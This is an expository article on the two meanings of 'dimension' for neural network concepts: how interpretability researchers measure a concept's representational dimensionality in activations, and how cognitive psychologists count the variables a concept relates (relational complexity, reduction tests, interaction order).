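# Representational dimensionality and relational complexity of neural network concepts

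## Two meanings of "dimension"

Researchers use the word "dimensions" for two different measures of a concept that a neural network has learned. Representational dimensionality is the number of independent directions or coordinates the network uses to represent the concept internally. Relational complexity is the number of variables a person must consider together in the most demanding step of using the concept. The two measures come from different fields and can differ greatly for the same concept.

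Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that examines how networks compute their outputs, includes the study of a network's internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that branch, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Examples include "a dog" and "words of praise", but the definition also allows concepts that have no natural description in human language. The study of how many variables a person can relate is part of cognitive psychology, and the main source on it here is *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998).

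Velocity, one of their examples, illustrates both measures. It is distance divided by time, V = s/t, a formula that relates three variables. (Physicists would call V speed, since the formula leaves out the direction of travel.) A speedometer shows velocity as one number, while a neural network that processes video may spread it over thousands.

### The numbers inside a network

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each piece of input, such as a token (a word or part of a word) in a language model, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The number of entries in this vector is the layer's width. Developers choose the width before training and usually report it as the "hidden dimension".

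Current open-weight models have widths in the thousands. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives 1,536 for the smallest model and 6,144 for the largest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 4,096 for the smaller of its two models and 7,168 for the larger. Models with the same width can differ greatly in overall size. Two of the K2-Horizon models have a width of 2,560, but one has about 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other about 37 billion.

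Width is ambiguous in the DeepSeek models because the stream of numbers passed between layers is four times as wide as the input to each layer. The larger model carries 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers per token between layers, but each layer takes 7,168 as input.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, often as one direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. This usage follows *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note by Olah that compares activations to the memory of a computer program. Someone who takes a program apart has to divide its memory into variables to understand it. Olah argues that activations need to be divided into features in the same way.

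An activation vector normally carries many features at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Here a(x) is the activation vector for the input x, each φ is one feature's direction, and each f(x) is a single number for how strongly that feature is present.

A layer's width can differ from the representational dimensionality of a concept it encodes. Suppose a layer has a width of three and encodes speed along the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). A speed of 3 then adds (2, 1, 2) to the activation vector, and a speed of 6 adds (4, 2, 4). All three entries change in proportion to speed, so one number is enough to give the position along the line. Speed therefore has a representational dimensionality of one in this layer, even though the layer's width is three. Speed could also be one-dimensional in a layer with a width of 7,168.

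The linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that features are directions, has exceptions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe language models that place the days of the week around a circle, which needs two coordinates. They also argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. In one experiment they survey, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple readouts, to recover properties from the activations of a model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white discs reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. The board was the same in both cases, so changing the feature definition was enough to turn a poor linear fit into an excellent one. A figure for representational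 dimensionality, whatever method produces it, also needs to be reported with its model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

### The variables in a concept

A relation is a set of allowed combinations of values. Its arguments are the slots those values fill, and its arity is the number of arguments. "Larger than" has arity two, and it includes the pair (cat, mouse) but not (mouse, cat). Formally, a relation of arity n is a subset of the Cartesian product S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, the set of all possible ways to fill the n slots.

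Velocity has arity three. If the slots are kilometres per hour, kilometres and hours, then (60, 120, 2) and (30, 60, 2) belong to the relation, but (60, 120, 3) does not. Halford and colleagues point out that people can reason with this relation without knowing any of the values. Anyone who understands velocity can say that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the velocity. To make that inference, a person has to keep the three slots distinct and know how they constrain one another.

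The velocity relation has an arity of three because any of its variables, velocity, distance or time, can be the unknown. Distance and time determine velocity, but velocity and time also determine distance, and velocity and distance determine time.

Interaction order is a related measure that counts only inputs. It is the largest number of inputs whose joint effect on an output cannot be written as a sum of effects of fewer inputs. For example, an extra kilometre adds more to velocity when the trip takes less time, so s/t cannot be written as a distance effect plus a time effect. Velocity in this form has an interaction order of two, one less than its arity, because arity also counts the output.

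Arity is the number of arguments in a relation as written. Relational complexity depends on how many variables a person has to consider at once when using the relation, so a long task can still have low complexity. Counting peas in a box, for example, takes many steps, but each step involves only a few things. A relation with many arguments may also be several simpler relations joined together, which a reduction test can reveal by splitting the relation and rejoining the parts. Adults seem to manage about four variables in one step, and they have two ways of handling concepts that exceed this.

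One is to form a chunk, which is several items treated as a single unit. The letters c, a and t become one chunk for anyone who can read the word "cat". A chunk can carry any amount of information. If "cat" is one of two equally likely words, it carries one bit, and if it is one of 32, it carries five bits, but it fills one slot either way.

The speedometer is the corresponding case for velocity. A driver who reads 60 km/h from the dial uses one variable and can compare it with a speed limit without thinking about distance or time. But the dial alone doesn't show the relation among the three variables. To work out how velocity changes when the distance grows and the time shrinks, the driver has to go back to V = s/t.

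Chunks let people build complex concepts from simpler ones. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time it takes, A = (V₂ − V₁)/t, which relates four variables. Without chunks, each velocity would appear as a distance and a time, and the formula would relate six. Acceleration can then become a chunk too, so the formula for force as mass times acceleration, F = MA, relates only three variables. Halford and colleagues suggest that much of expertise consists of having useful chunks.

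The other way is segmentation, which means doing a task in successive steps. A student can find an acceleration by working out V₁, then V₂, then the difference between them, then dividing by the time. Each step relates three variables. Segmentation keeps the relations visible, unlike a chunk, but it requires a workable order of steps. Someone who has not been taught the order must plan it, which requires seeing how the parts of the task fit together. People may therefore be least able to use segmentation on the unfamiliar concepts for which they most need it.

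### One word for both counts

Halford and colleagues call each argument of a relation a dimension because each is a source of variation. One can picture a relation with n arguments as a set of points in a space with n axes. Velocity is three-dimensional in this sense, with one axis each for V, s and t.

Engineers have an equally good reason to call the entries of an activation vector dimensions, since each entry is also an axis of a space. In their 1998 discussion of neural networks, Halford and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the dimensionality of a relational concept with "the number of elements in a vector", which people also call "dimension".

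In their own model, the two numbers can differ widely. The model uses one vector as a label for the relation and one vector for each argument. It stores every product of one element from each vector in a grid called a tensor. Velocity needs four vectors, one for the label and one each for V, s and t. If each vector has 10 elements, the grid holds 10⁴ = 10,000 numbers. If each has 20, it holds 160,000, although the relation still has three arguments. A chunked velocity, with a label and one argument, would need 10² = 100 numbers with 10-element vectors.

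In this model the two counts are connected, because each argument adds an axis to the grid. Modern language models have no such rule. The layers of DeepSeek's larger model are 7,168 wide whether the text concerns a single property, such as "red", or a proportion, a/b = c/d, which relates four variables. The width therefore does not indicate the arity of any particular concept.

### Velocity in trained networks

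Experiments on motion show that representational dimensionality does not measure the number of variables either, though it is a better candidate than width because it concerns one concept at a time.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, simulated videos of a rolling ball and looked for its motion in the activations of networks that process video. They measured speed in pixels per frame, a distance divided by a time. Linear probes could recover speed from the early layers onwards, but the ball's direction of travel only from about a third of the way through the network. They then removed one readable direction in activation space after another until the probes performed no better than chance. The ball's direction of travel took up roughly 40–50 independent features at the depth where it first became readable, and up to 80 near the output.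 Speed also occupied many dimensions.

Yet the direction of travel in these videos is a single variable, an angle. The large count describes how the network stores that angle, and this count varies from layer to layer.

Results differ in other networks. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) examined models that generate video by gradually removing noise. Probes on the activations recovered the basic quantities of motion precisely, even when the input was so noisy that probes on it performed at chance. *RigidBench* (2026) tested a video generator named Wan and found that position and contact between objects were readable from the first block of layers, but velocity was only weakly readable. *RigidBench* also cautions that a successful probe shows that a signal can be decoded, but not that the network uses it. This caution applies to all these results.

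Probing is also limited as a way to count variables. A probe that recovers speed shows that the activations encode its value, but not whether they also represent how speed depends on distance and time. The network might store that relation in some other form, or it might store only the result.

### Two errors

One error is to treat many dimensions as many variables. People can relate about four variables in one step, so a reader who learns that the direction of travel takes up 40–50 dimensions might conclude that it is ten times too complex for a person. This overstates the gap between the model's concept and human understanding.

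The opposite error is to read few dimensions as few variables. Suppose that researchers find a network in which speed lies along a single direction. The dial reading has one variable, and anyone can grasp it at once, but a person needs a relation among three variables to predict how speed will change. Overlooking that relation does little harm with speed, because most adults already know the formula. With an unfamiliar concept, a single direction could stand for a relation among many variables that nobody has worked out, and the distance would then look too small.

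People who hope to learn something new from a model's concepts have to judge which ones a person could hold in mind and which they would first need to break into parts. If they count the wrong kind of dimension, they may give up on a concept that people could learn, or believe they understand one when they can only recognise its value.

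## Measuring how many dimensions a concept takes up

Researchers have at least five ways to count the dimensions a concept takes up in a layer: the layer's width, the rank of a linear readout, the participation ratio, the intrinsic dimension, and the number of active features in a sparse dictionary. These measures can give very different numbers for the same concept. The main example will be the days of the week, because several teams have measured them and the concept has only one variable, the day.

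### Width

A layer's width is the easiest count to obtain, and it is exact and needs no data. It also limits how many dimensions a concept can take up, since a layer with 4,096 entries cannot have more than 4,096 independent directions. But the width is the same for every concept in the layer.

### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe is a matrix with one row for each output, and each row has one weight for every entry of the activation vector.

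Suppose the three-entry layer that encodes speed along the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) has the activation vector (3, 1, 1). A probe whose weights are the entries of that direction gives 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 3, so the speed is 3. The probe has three weights but only one row, so its rank is one. In a layer of width 4,096, a probe for speed has 4,096 weights and still has rank one, because together the weights specify a single direction.

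Researchers can also count directions by erasing them. A speed of 3 contributes (2, 1, 2) to the activation vector (3, 1, 1). Subtracting this contribution leaves (1, 0, −1), for which the probe gives 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. If no other linear probe can recover the speed from what remains, one direction held all the linearly readable information about speed.

The days of the week need a rank of two. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, trained a probe to place each day on a circle, with target outputs cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7) for day number α. If Monday is 0, its target is (1, 0), and Tuesday's is (0.62, 0.78). A probe with one row would put the days on a straight line, and no line keeps every day next to both of its neighbours.

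Rank has the advantage of describing a named concept, but the researcher's choice of outputs partly determines the result. A probe with two outputs can have a rank of at most two, while a probe with seven outputs, one for each day of the week, could have a rank of up to seven on the same activations.

Erasure can also count the same information more than once. Suppose a layer has two entries that both always equal the speed. If one probe reads the first entry and a researcher then deletes that entry, another probe can still read the speed from the second, which gives a count of two. But the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on one line, and removing the direction (1, 1) erases the speed in one step. Joseph and colleagues found 40–50 directions for a ball's direction of travel. Most of these may be redundant in the same way, since a linear readout of an angle needs only a cosine and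 a sine.

### Participation ratio

Rank counts a weak direction the same as a strong one. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a readout of rank ten in which two directions account for 95% of the variance. For many purposes, such a readout is close to two-dimensional.

The participation ratio expresses this as a number. A researcher collects activation vectors, subtracts their average and computes the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

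PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the variances are 5, 5 and 0, the participation ratio is 10²/(25 + 25) = 2. If they are 9, 1 and 0, it is 10²/(81 + 1) ≈ 1.2. The rank is two in both cases. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that the participation ratio never exceeds the rank, and equals it only when all the non-zero variances are the same. The tutorial's readout has a ratio of about 2.2 if the variance is spread evenly within each group of directions. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle have a ratio of exactly 2, because they vary equally along both axes.

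Effective rank is a similar measure that uses the entropy of the eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that it responds more to a long tail of small variances. The tutorial's readout would have an effective rank of about 2.6. The paper also found that not subtracting the average lowers the values, because the direction of the average then dominates.

The participation ratio needs no probe and no choice of outputs, but it measures variance, and a direction with little variance can still affect what the network does. A low value can also be a sign of a fault, so it does not by itself show that a network is understandable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applied the measure to small language models, using a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the five training runs that converged, the ratio averaged 98 to 107 over the first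 five layers, out of a possible 768. In the runs the paper excluded, it was 30 to 46, and in two of these it fell to 2.2 and 1.1 in one layer. The excluded runs scored higher on the paper's test of legibility because less variety remained to predict.

### Intrinsic dimension

Rank and participation ratio both count straight directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on a shape, which may be curved. A circle takes up two straight directions, but its intrinsic dimension is one because the angle alone specifies a position on it. The surface of a sphere has an intrinsic dimension of two.

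Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors. The TwoNN method takes each vector's distance to its nearest neighbour and to its second-nearest, and divides the second distance by the first to get a ratio μ. In a high-dimensional space, the volume around a point grows so quickly with distance that the second neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than the first. Ratios close to one therefore indicate a high dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the estimate for n vectors as

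d = n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ)

If four vectors have ratios of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios add up to 3.58 and the estimated dimension is 4/3.58 = 1.1. If the ratios are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the logarithms add up to 0.88 and the estimate is 4.6. Real studies use thousands of vectors. A more general method, GRIDE, compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th, so that researchers can check whether the estimate holds at different scales.

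Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are far below the models' width. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found intrinsic dimensions on the order of 10 in five models with a width of 4,096. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 open-weight models with widths from 768 to 4,096 as they answered multiple-choice questions and simple generated problems. Most of their estimates fell between 5 and 37. Both teams saw the estimate rise towards the middle layers and then fall, although Joshi and colleagues saw this clearly only in the output of one component of each layer. Cheng and colleagues also found that the peak shrank when the models read shuffled text and was absent in untrained models, which suggests that it reflects something the models learned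 about language.

One reason not to take measured dimensions literally is that they can depend on how many different words are in the sample. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 samples that each ended in the word of interest. Nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun sample had more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When both classes had 25 words with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

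The reversal happens because activations cluster by word. If a sample repeats each word many times, all the neighbours in the calculation can be other uses of the same word, and the estimate measures how that word varies with context. If each word appears only a few times, the neighbours must include other words, and the estimate measures how words differ from one another. The switch starts when the number of different words reaches N/k, where N is the number of activations in the sample and k is the rank of the farthest neighbour used. Here that is 10,000/128, or about 78 words. There were fewer different prepositions than this and far more different nouns, so the first comparison measured variation with context for prepositions and differences between words for nouns. Osman and colleagues confirmed the formula in eight models.

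*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It proves that intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, which is true of almost all neural networks. Such a layer can bend a line into a curve, but cannot make the line fill a surface. The estimates do increase in the early layers, so they cannot be tracking the true intrinsic dimension, even with a constant bias. The common methods also underestimate high dimensions, and the error grows with the dimension.

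Schulte and Rügamer do not dispute that the rise and fall is real. They found that it closely follows the entropy of the eigenvalues, and suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance is spread over straight directions. If so, the estimates are closer to a participation ratio than to a count of coordinates on a curved shape, and a figure such as 5 to 37 is best read as describing how a particular set of activations is spread out.

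### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

The counts so far cannot exceed a layer's width, but the number of features in the layer can, because of superposition, in which a network assigns features to directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning each was absent about 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

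In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The reading along its own direction is 1. The readings are cos 72° = 0.31 along the directions of its neighbours, features 2 and 5, and cos 144° = −0.81 along the other two. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes all the false readings. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active. The reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, the inactive feature between them, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The threshold then removes both active features and keeps an inactive one, so superposition works well only if few features are active at once.

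A layer with n entries has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) connects this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components. Recovery is possible under certain conditions if most of the components are zero.

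A sparse autoencoder is a small network that applies this idea to activations. It learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting or penalising the number of active features, which keeps most of the weights at zero for any one input. The dictionary has more directions than the activation vector has dimensions because each overlapping feature needs its own direction.

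Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained such dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096. The dictionaries were 8 or 16 times as wide, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, of which 64, 128 or 256 were active at once. In the smaller dictionary, 64 active features are about 0.2% of the total.

Researchers can use a sparse dictionary to separate features that share a layer, without naming a concept in advance. But the dictionary's size does not measure a concept's dimensionality, because the researcher chooses it. The number of active features doesn't either, because those features represent everything the network encodes about the text at that point, not just one concept.

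Counting only the features that respond to one concept is also unreliable, because a dictionary may split the concept into pieces, and the count is then likely to overstate how many dimensions the concept takes up. For calendar years, Bhalla and colleagues found some features that depended on the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Across the concepts they tested, the reconstruction kept improving until they had combined many more features than the concept had dimensions.

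### Circles and curves

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping dictionary features that pointed in similar directions and examining the space each group covered. With this method, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

Two coordinates may form one two-dimensional feature or be two separate features plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active at the same time. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts. A circle does not split in this way because its coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, when the first coordinate is at its maximum, the second must be zero. Real activations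 satisfy the definition only approximately, so the team scored how reducible features were. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score.

The researchers also tested whether models use the circle. On 49 modular addition questions, such as which day comes two days after Monday, Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector, so two coordinates were nearly sufficient for this task. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 questions right.

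Other concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces, which researchers call manifolds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text on low-dimensional manifolds, which it uses to decide where to break the line. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B places colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl.

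A smooth curve through data points does not prove that the positions between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early" and "very late" move a weekday's activation towards the previous and the next day, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. These shifted the activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

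They then moved activations halfway towards the next or previous day and asked the model to predict an hour, such as when a train leaves. This changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represented the time of day mostly outside that plane. When a sentence was evenly divided between two days, the activations stayed near one day or the other rather than falling between them, and moved 21–27% closer to the circle's centre.

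Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of their evidence is that small changes to an activation have the least effect near the seven days, though they acknowledge that this is not yet a proven sign of separate states. Days are discrete to begin with, so the result may not carry over to colour or temperature. The seven states lie in a plane, so the rank is two. An intrinsic dimension of one would be right for a continuous circle, but it would imply values between the days that the model does not appear to use.

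### Separating a concept from its context

Participation ratio and intrinsic dimension describe a whole set of activations, which usually varies with more than the concept of interest. For example, Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The direction with the most variance represented the time, and the weekday circle lay in the next two directions. Using the dimensionality of the whole set as the dimensionality of the weekday would have wrongly included the time.

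The problem is greater in ordinary text. When the team collected web excerpts that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 times the radius between neighbouring days. They then made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven from each version's activation. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clusters appeared. Most of the original scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days together.

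The same procedure works for any concept whose values a researcher can swap while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The number of values limits how many dimensions the procedure can find. For example, seven points can span at most six directions once their average is subtracted, however wide the layer is.

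## Counting the variables a concept relates

To count the variables in a concept, a researcher starts from a description of the concept and of how people use it, not from activation vectors. The count takes four steps:

1. Name the variables, meaning everything that can differ from one case to the next.
2. Write the concept as a relation, either by listing the allowed combinations of values or by giving a rule for them.
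3. Apply the reduction test. Split the relation into relations with fewer arguments, rejoin them, and check whether the original comes back unchanged.
4. Find the easiest procedure by which a person could use the concept, and count the variables in its most demanding step.

The third step gives the arity after reduction, and the fourth gives the relational complexity. These two numbers can differ from each other and from the interaction order.

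### Naming the variables

Anything that stays constant does not count as a variable. Halford, Wilson and Phillips illustrate this in a reply to their critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, with two sets of equations to solve for x. Every equation has five symbols. In the first set (x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8), the unknown, the number added and the total all vary, so the complexity is three. In the second set (x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6), the number added is always 1, so the complexity is two.

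The number of variables a concept relates depends on the range of cases considered. Velocity relates three variables in general, but only two if every trip takes exactly an hour, because time is then constant.

If several inputs determine an output, the output also counts as an argument of the relation. Halford and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation has two arguments, money and restaurant. It has three if the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, and four if hunger does so as well.

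### The reduction test

Halford and colleagues demonstrate the test on three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts form a relation among a person, a game and a location, made up of the triples (John, tennis, school), (John, soccer, park) and (Mark, soccer, park).

Splitting the relation at the game gives two lists of pairs. The first records who played what: (John, tennis), (John, soccer) and (Mark, soccer). The second records where each game took place: (tennis, school) and (soccer, park). Matching the two lists on the game recovers the three original triples and no others, so the relation is binary after reduction, although it was written with three arguments.

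If we add a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school, the second list gains the pair (soccer, school). Matching the lists then produces (John, soccer, school), which is not one of the four facts. Rejoining can add combinations but never removes any, so an extra combination shows that the split lost information. Splitting at the person or at the location also produces extra combinations. The relation is now ternary because the game no longer determines the location. John played soccer only at the park, while Mark played it at both places.

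If John also played soccer at the school, the extra triple is true and the relation is binary again. But a list of facts is usually only a sample. If John did play there and nobody recorded it, the test gives an arity of three for a relation whose arity is two.

Halford and colleagues rejoin two lists of pairs at a time. A stricter check also uses the remaining list, here the pairs of person and location, and accepts a triple only if all three of its pairs appear in the lists. This gives the same result for the four facts, and still wrongly accepts (John, soccer, school), because John played soccer, someone played soccer at the school, and John played something at the school.

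The additional list does make a difference for transitive inference, one of Halford and colleagues' main examples. They treat an inference such as "John is taller than Mary, and Mary is taller than Sue, so John is taller than Sue" as a relation among two premises and a conclusion. Four people a, b, c and d, ordered from tallest to shortest, give four such inferences. Splitting the list of inferences at the second premise and rejoining it adds two invalid ones, such as "a is taller than c, and c is taller than d, so b is taller than d". Halford and colleagues conclude that transitive inference is ternary. However, a third list, of which first premises go with which conclusions, rules out both invalid inferences. For example, "a is taller than c" never leads to "b is taller than d" in the original list. Three binary relations are therefore enough to recover the original four inferences.

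This weakens the formal argument but leaves a psychological one. A person can check a finished inference pair by pair, but as Halford and colleagues explain in their reply, producing the conclusion requires considering both premises together. "John is smarter than Stan" leaves John in first or second place, and "Tom is smarter than John" leaves him in second or third, so he must be second. They cite 1986 experiments by Maybery, Bain and Halford, which confirmed that considering the premises jointly adds to the mental load. The reduction test applies to the structure of a relation, so a separate analysis has to establish what a person must do with it.

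### The most demanding step

Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity by the least demanding strategy that people can use to do it. A computer procedure may not count, because people may be unable to follow it.

The definition can give a much lower number than a count of everything in the task. For example, putting eight items in order requires a relation with only three arguments. Two psychologists who commented on the theory, Chalmers and McGonigle, took it to imply eight, and the reply to them explains why three are enough. Suppose a person learns that A is larger than C, and writes AC. On learning that A is larger than B, the person can write either ABC or ACB. Learning that B is larger than C then settles the order as ABC. The person places each further item by the same kind of comparison, and no step involves more than three items.

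Children's performance also depends on the conditions of the task. Children who hear the premises one at a time and can place a block for each only have to consider one relation per decision. Halford and colleagues report that children do much better under these conditions than when they have to combine the premises in their heads.

A proportion relates four variables, as in 4/8 = 12/24, but a person can check it by calculating 4/8 = 0.5, then 12/24 = 0.5, and comparing the results. Each calculation relates three variables, so following this procedure has a complexity of three. Planning the procedure, or understanding why it works, has a complexity of four because the person has to represent how all four numbers are related.

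Two problems with the same mathematical form can also differ in difficulty. One example is a riddle that asks what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is a Friday. If Sunday is day 1 and x stands for tomorrow, the riddle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Most adults can solve the equation in familiar steps, each with at most three variables, to get x = 4, which is Wednesday. The riddle is much harder because people must first work out how its parts fit together, and they have no familiar procedure for that. A researcher therefore needs evidence of how people do a task before assigning it a complexity.

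### Interaction order

Interaction order applies to a function, which has inputs and an output. Statisticians find it with the functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the analysis of variance. It writes a function of n inputs as a sum of terms:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

The first term, f₀, is the average output. Each fᵢ is the effect of one input alone, each fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two inputs beyond their separate effects, and so on up to a term for all n inputs. The term for a group of inputs is the output averaged over all the other inputs, with the group's values held fixed, minus the terms for every smaller group within that group, including f₀. The interaction order is the size of the largest group whose term is not zero. The decomposition assumes that the inputs vary independently.

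The sum of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, averages 1. If the first bit is 1, the average rises to 1.5, so that bit has an effect of +0.5 on its own. The second bit has the same effect. These two separate effects account for the whole sum, so the joint term is zero and the interaction order is one.

The parity of the same two bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.5. If the first bit is 1, the parity still averages 0.5, because the second bit is equally likely to make it odd or even. The same holds for any value of either bit, so both single-bit terms are zero. The joint term accounts for all the variation, and is +0.5 when the bits differ and −0.5 when they match. With n bits, the parity averages 0.5 until every bit is known, so every term between the average and the n-way term is zero.

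For n of at least two, the three counts compare as follows:

| Count | Sum of n numbers | Parity of n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction order | 1 | n |
| Arity after reduction | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| Peak arity of a step-by-step procedure | 3 | 3 |

The sum and the parity have different interaction orders because adding 5 to one number raises the sum by 5 whatever the other numbers are, while whether changing a bit from 0 to 1 makes the parity odd or even depends on all the other bits.

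The arity after reduction is the same because the reduction test depends only on which combinations are allowed. In a + b + c = d, any three values can be chosen freely if the fourth is set to fit. A list that leaves out one of the four variables therefore allows every combination of the other three. Rejoining such lists allows every combination of all four, including the false sum 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The same reasoning applies to parity.

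The peak arity is three because a person can keep a running total, so each step relates only the total so far, the next number and the new total. For parity, the running total is just "odd so far" or "even so far". The running total is a new variable introduced by the procedure. The reduction test does not find this shortcut because it may only split and rejoin the original variables.

Halford and colleagues often explain arity by analogy with ANOVA, equating an interaction among N factors with a relation among N + 1 variables. This equivalence holds for parity but not for the sum, which has n + 1 arguments and no interactions. Peak arity is more useful for calculating an output, and interaction order is more useful for predicting how changing one input will affect it. If the interaction order is one, the change has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. If it is two, any number of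 other inputs may alter the effect, but each does so separately, and their contributions add up.

### Effective dimension

A function's highest-order interaction can be so weak that it hardly matters. Researchers in numerical integration, who calculate averages of complicated functions, therefore distinguish a function's nominal dimension (its number of inputs) from its effective dimension.

*ANOVA decomposition of convex piecewise linear functions* describes two versions of effective dimension, both based on the share of the output's variance that comes from each ANOVA term. In the superposition sense, the effective dimension is the smallest s for which the terms that involve at most s inputs account for a set share of the variance, usually 99%. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest s for which the terms that involve only the first s inputs account for that share. At the 99% threshold,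 a sum of 360 equally variable numbers has an effective dimension of 1 in the superposition sense and 357 in the truncation sense.

The best-known example comes from finance. Quasi-Monte Carlo integration, which spreads its sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, had worked surprisingly well on problems with many inputs, where its theoretical advantage over random sampling might not appear at practical sample sizes. Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen (1997), in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, examined functions with up to 360 inputs and attributed the success to a low effective dimension.

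In *Assessing Linearity in High Dimensions* (Owen, 2000), one of the three researchers describes the function more plainly as the present value of a portfolio of thirty-year mortgages, with one input for each month's change in interest rates. A change affects both how much future payments are worth today and how many borrowers repay early, and early repayment reduces all later payments. Although the function looked highly nonlinear, a sampling method that works especially well on additive functions was very accurate, which showed that the function was nearly additive. The researchers then inspected each input's separate effect and found that the function was also nearly linear.

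Caflisch and colleagues also reduced the effective dimension by describing the same interest rates with different inputs. They used a Brownian bridge, in which the first input sets where a random path ends, the next sets its midpoint, and later ones fill in smaller and smaller details, so the first few inputs determine most of the path's shape.

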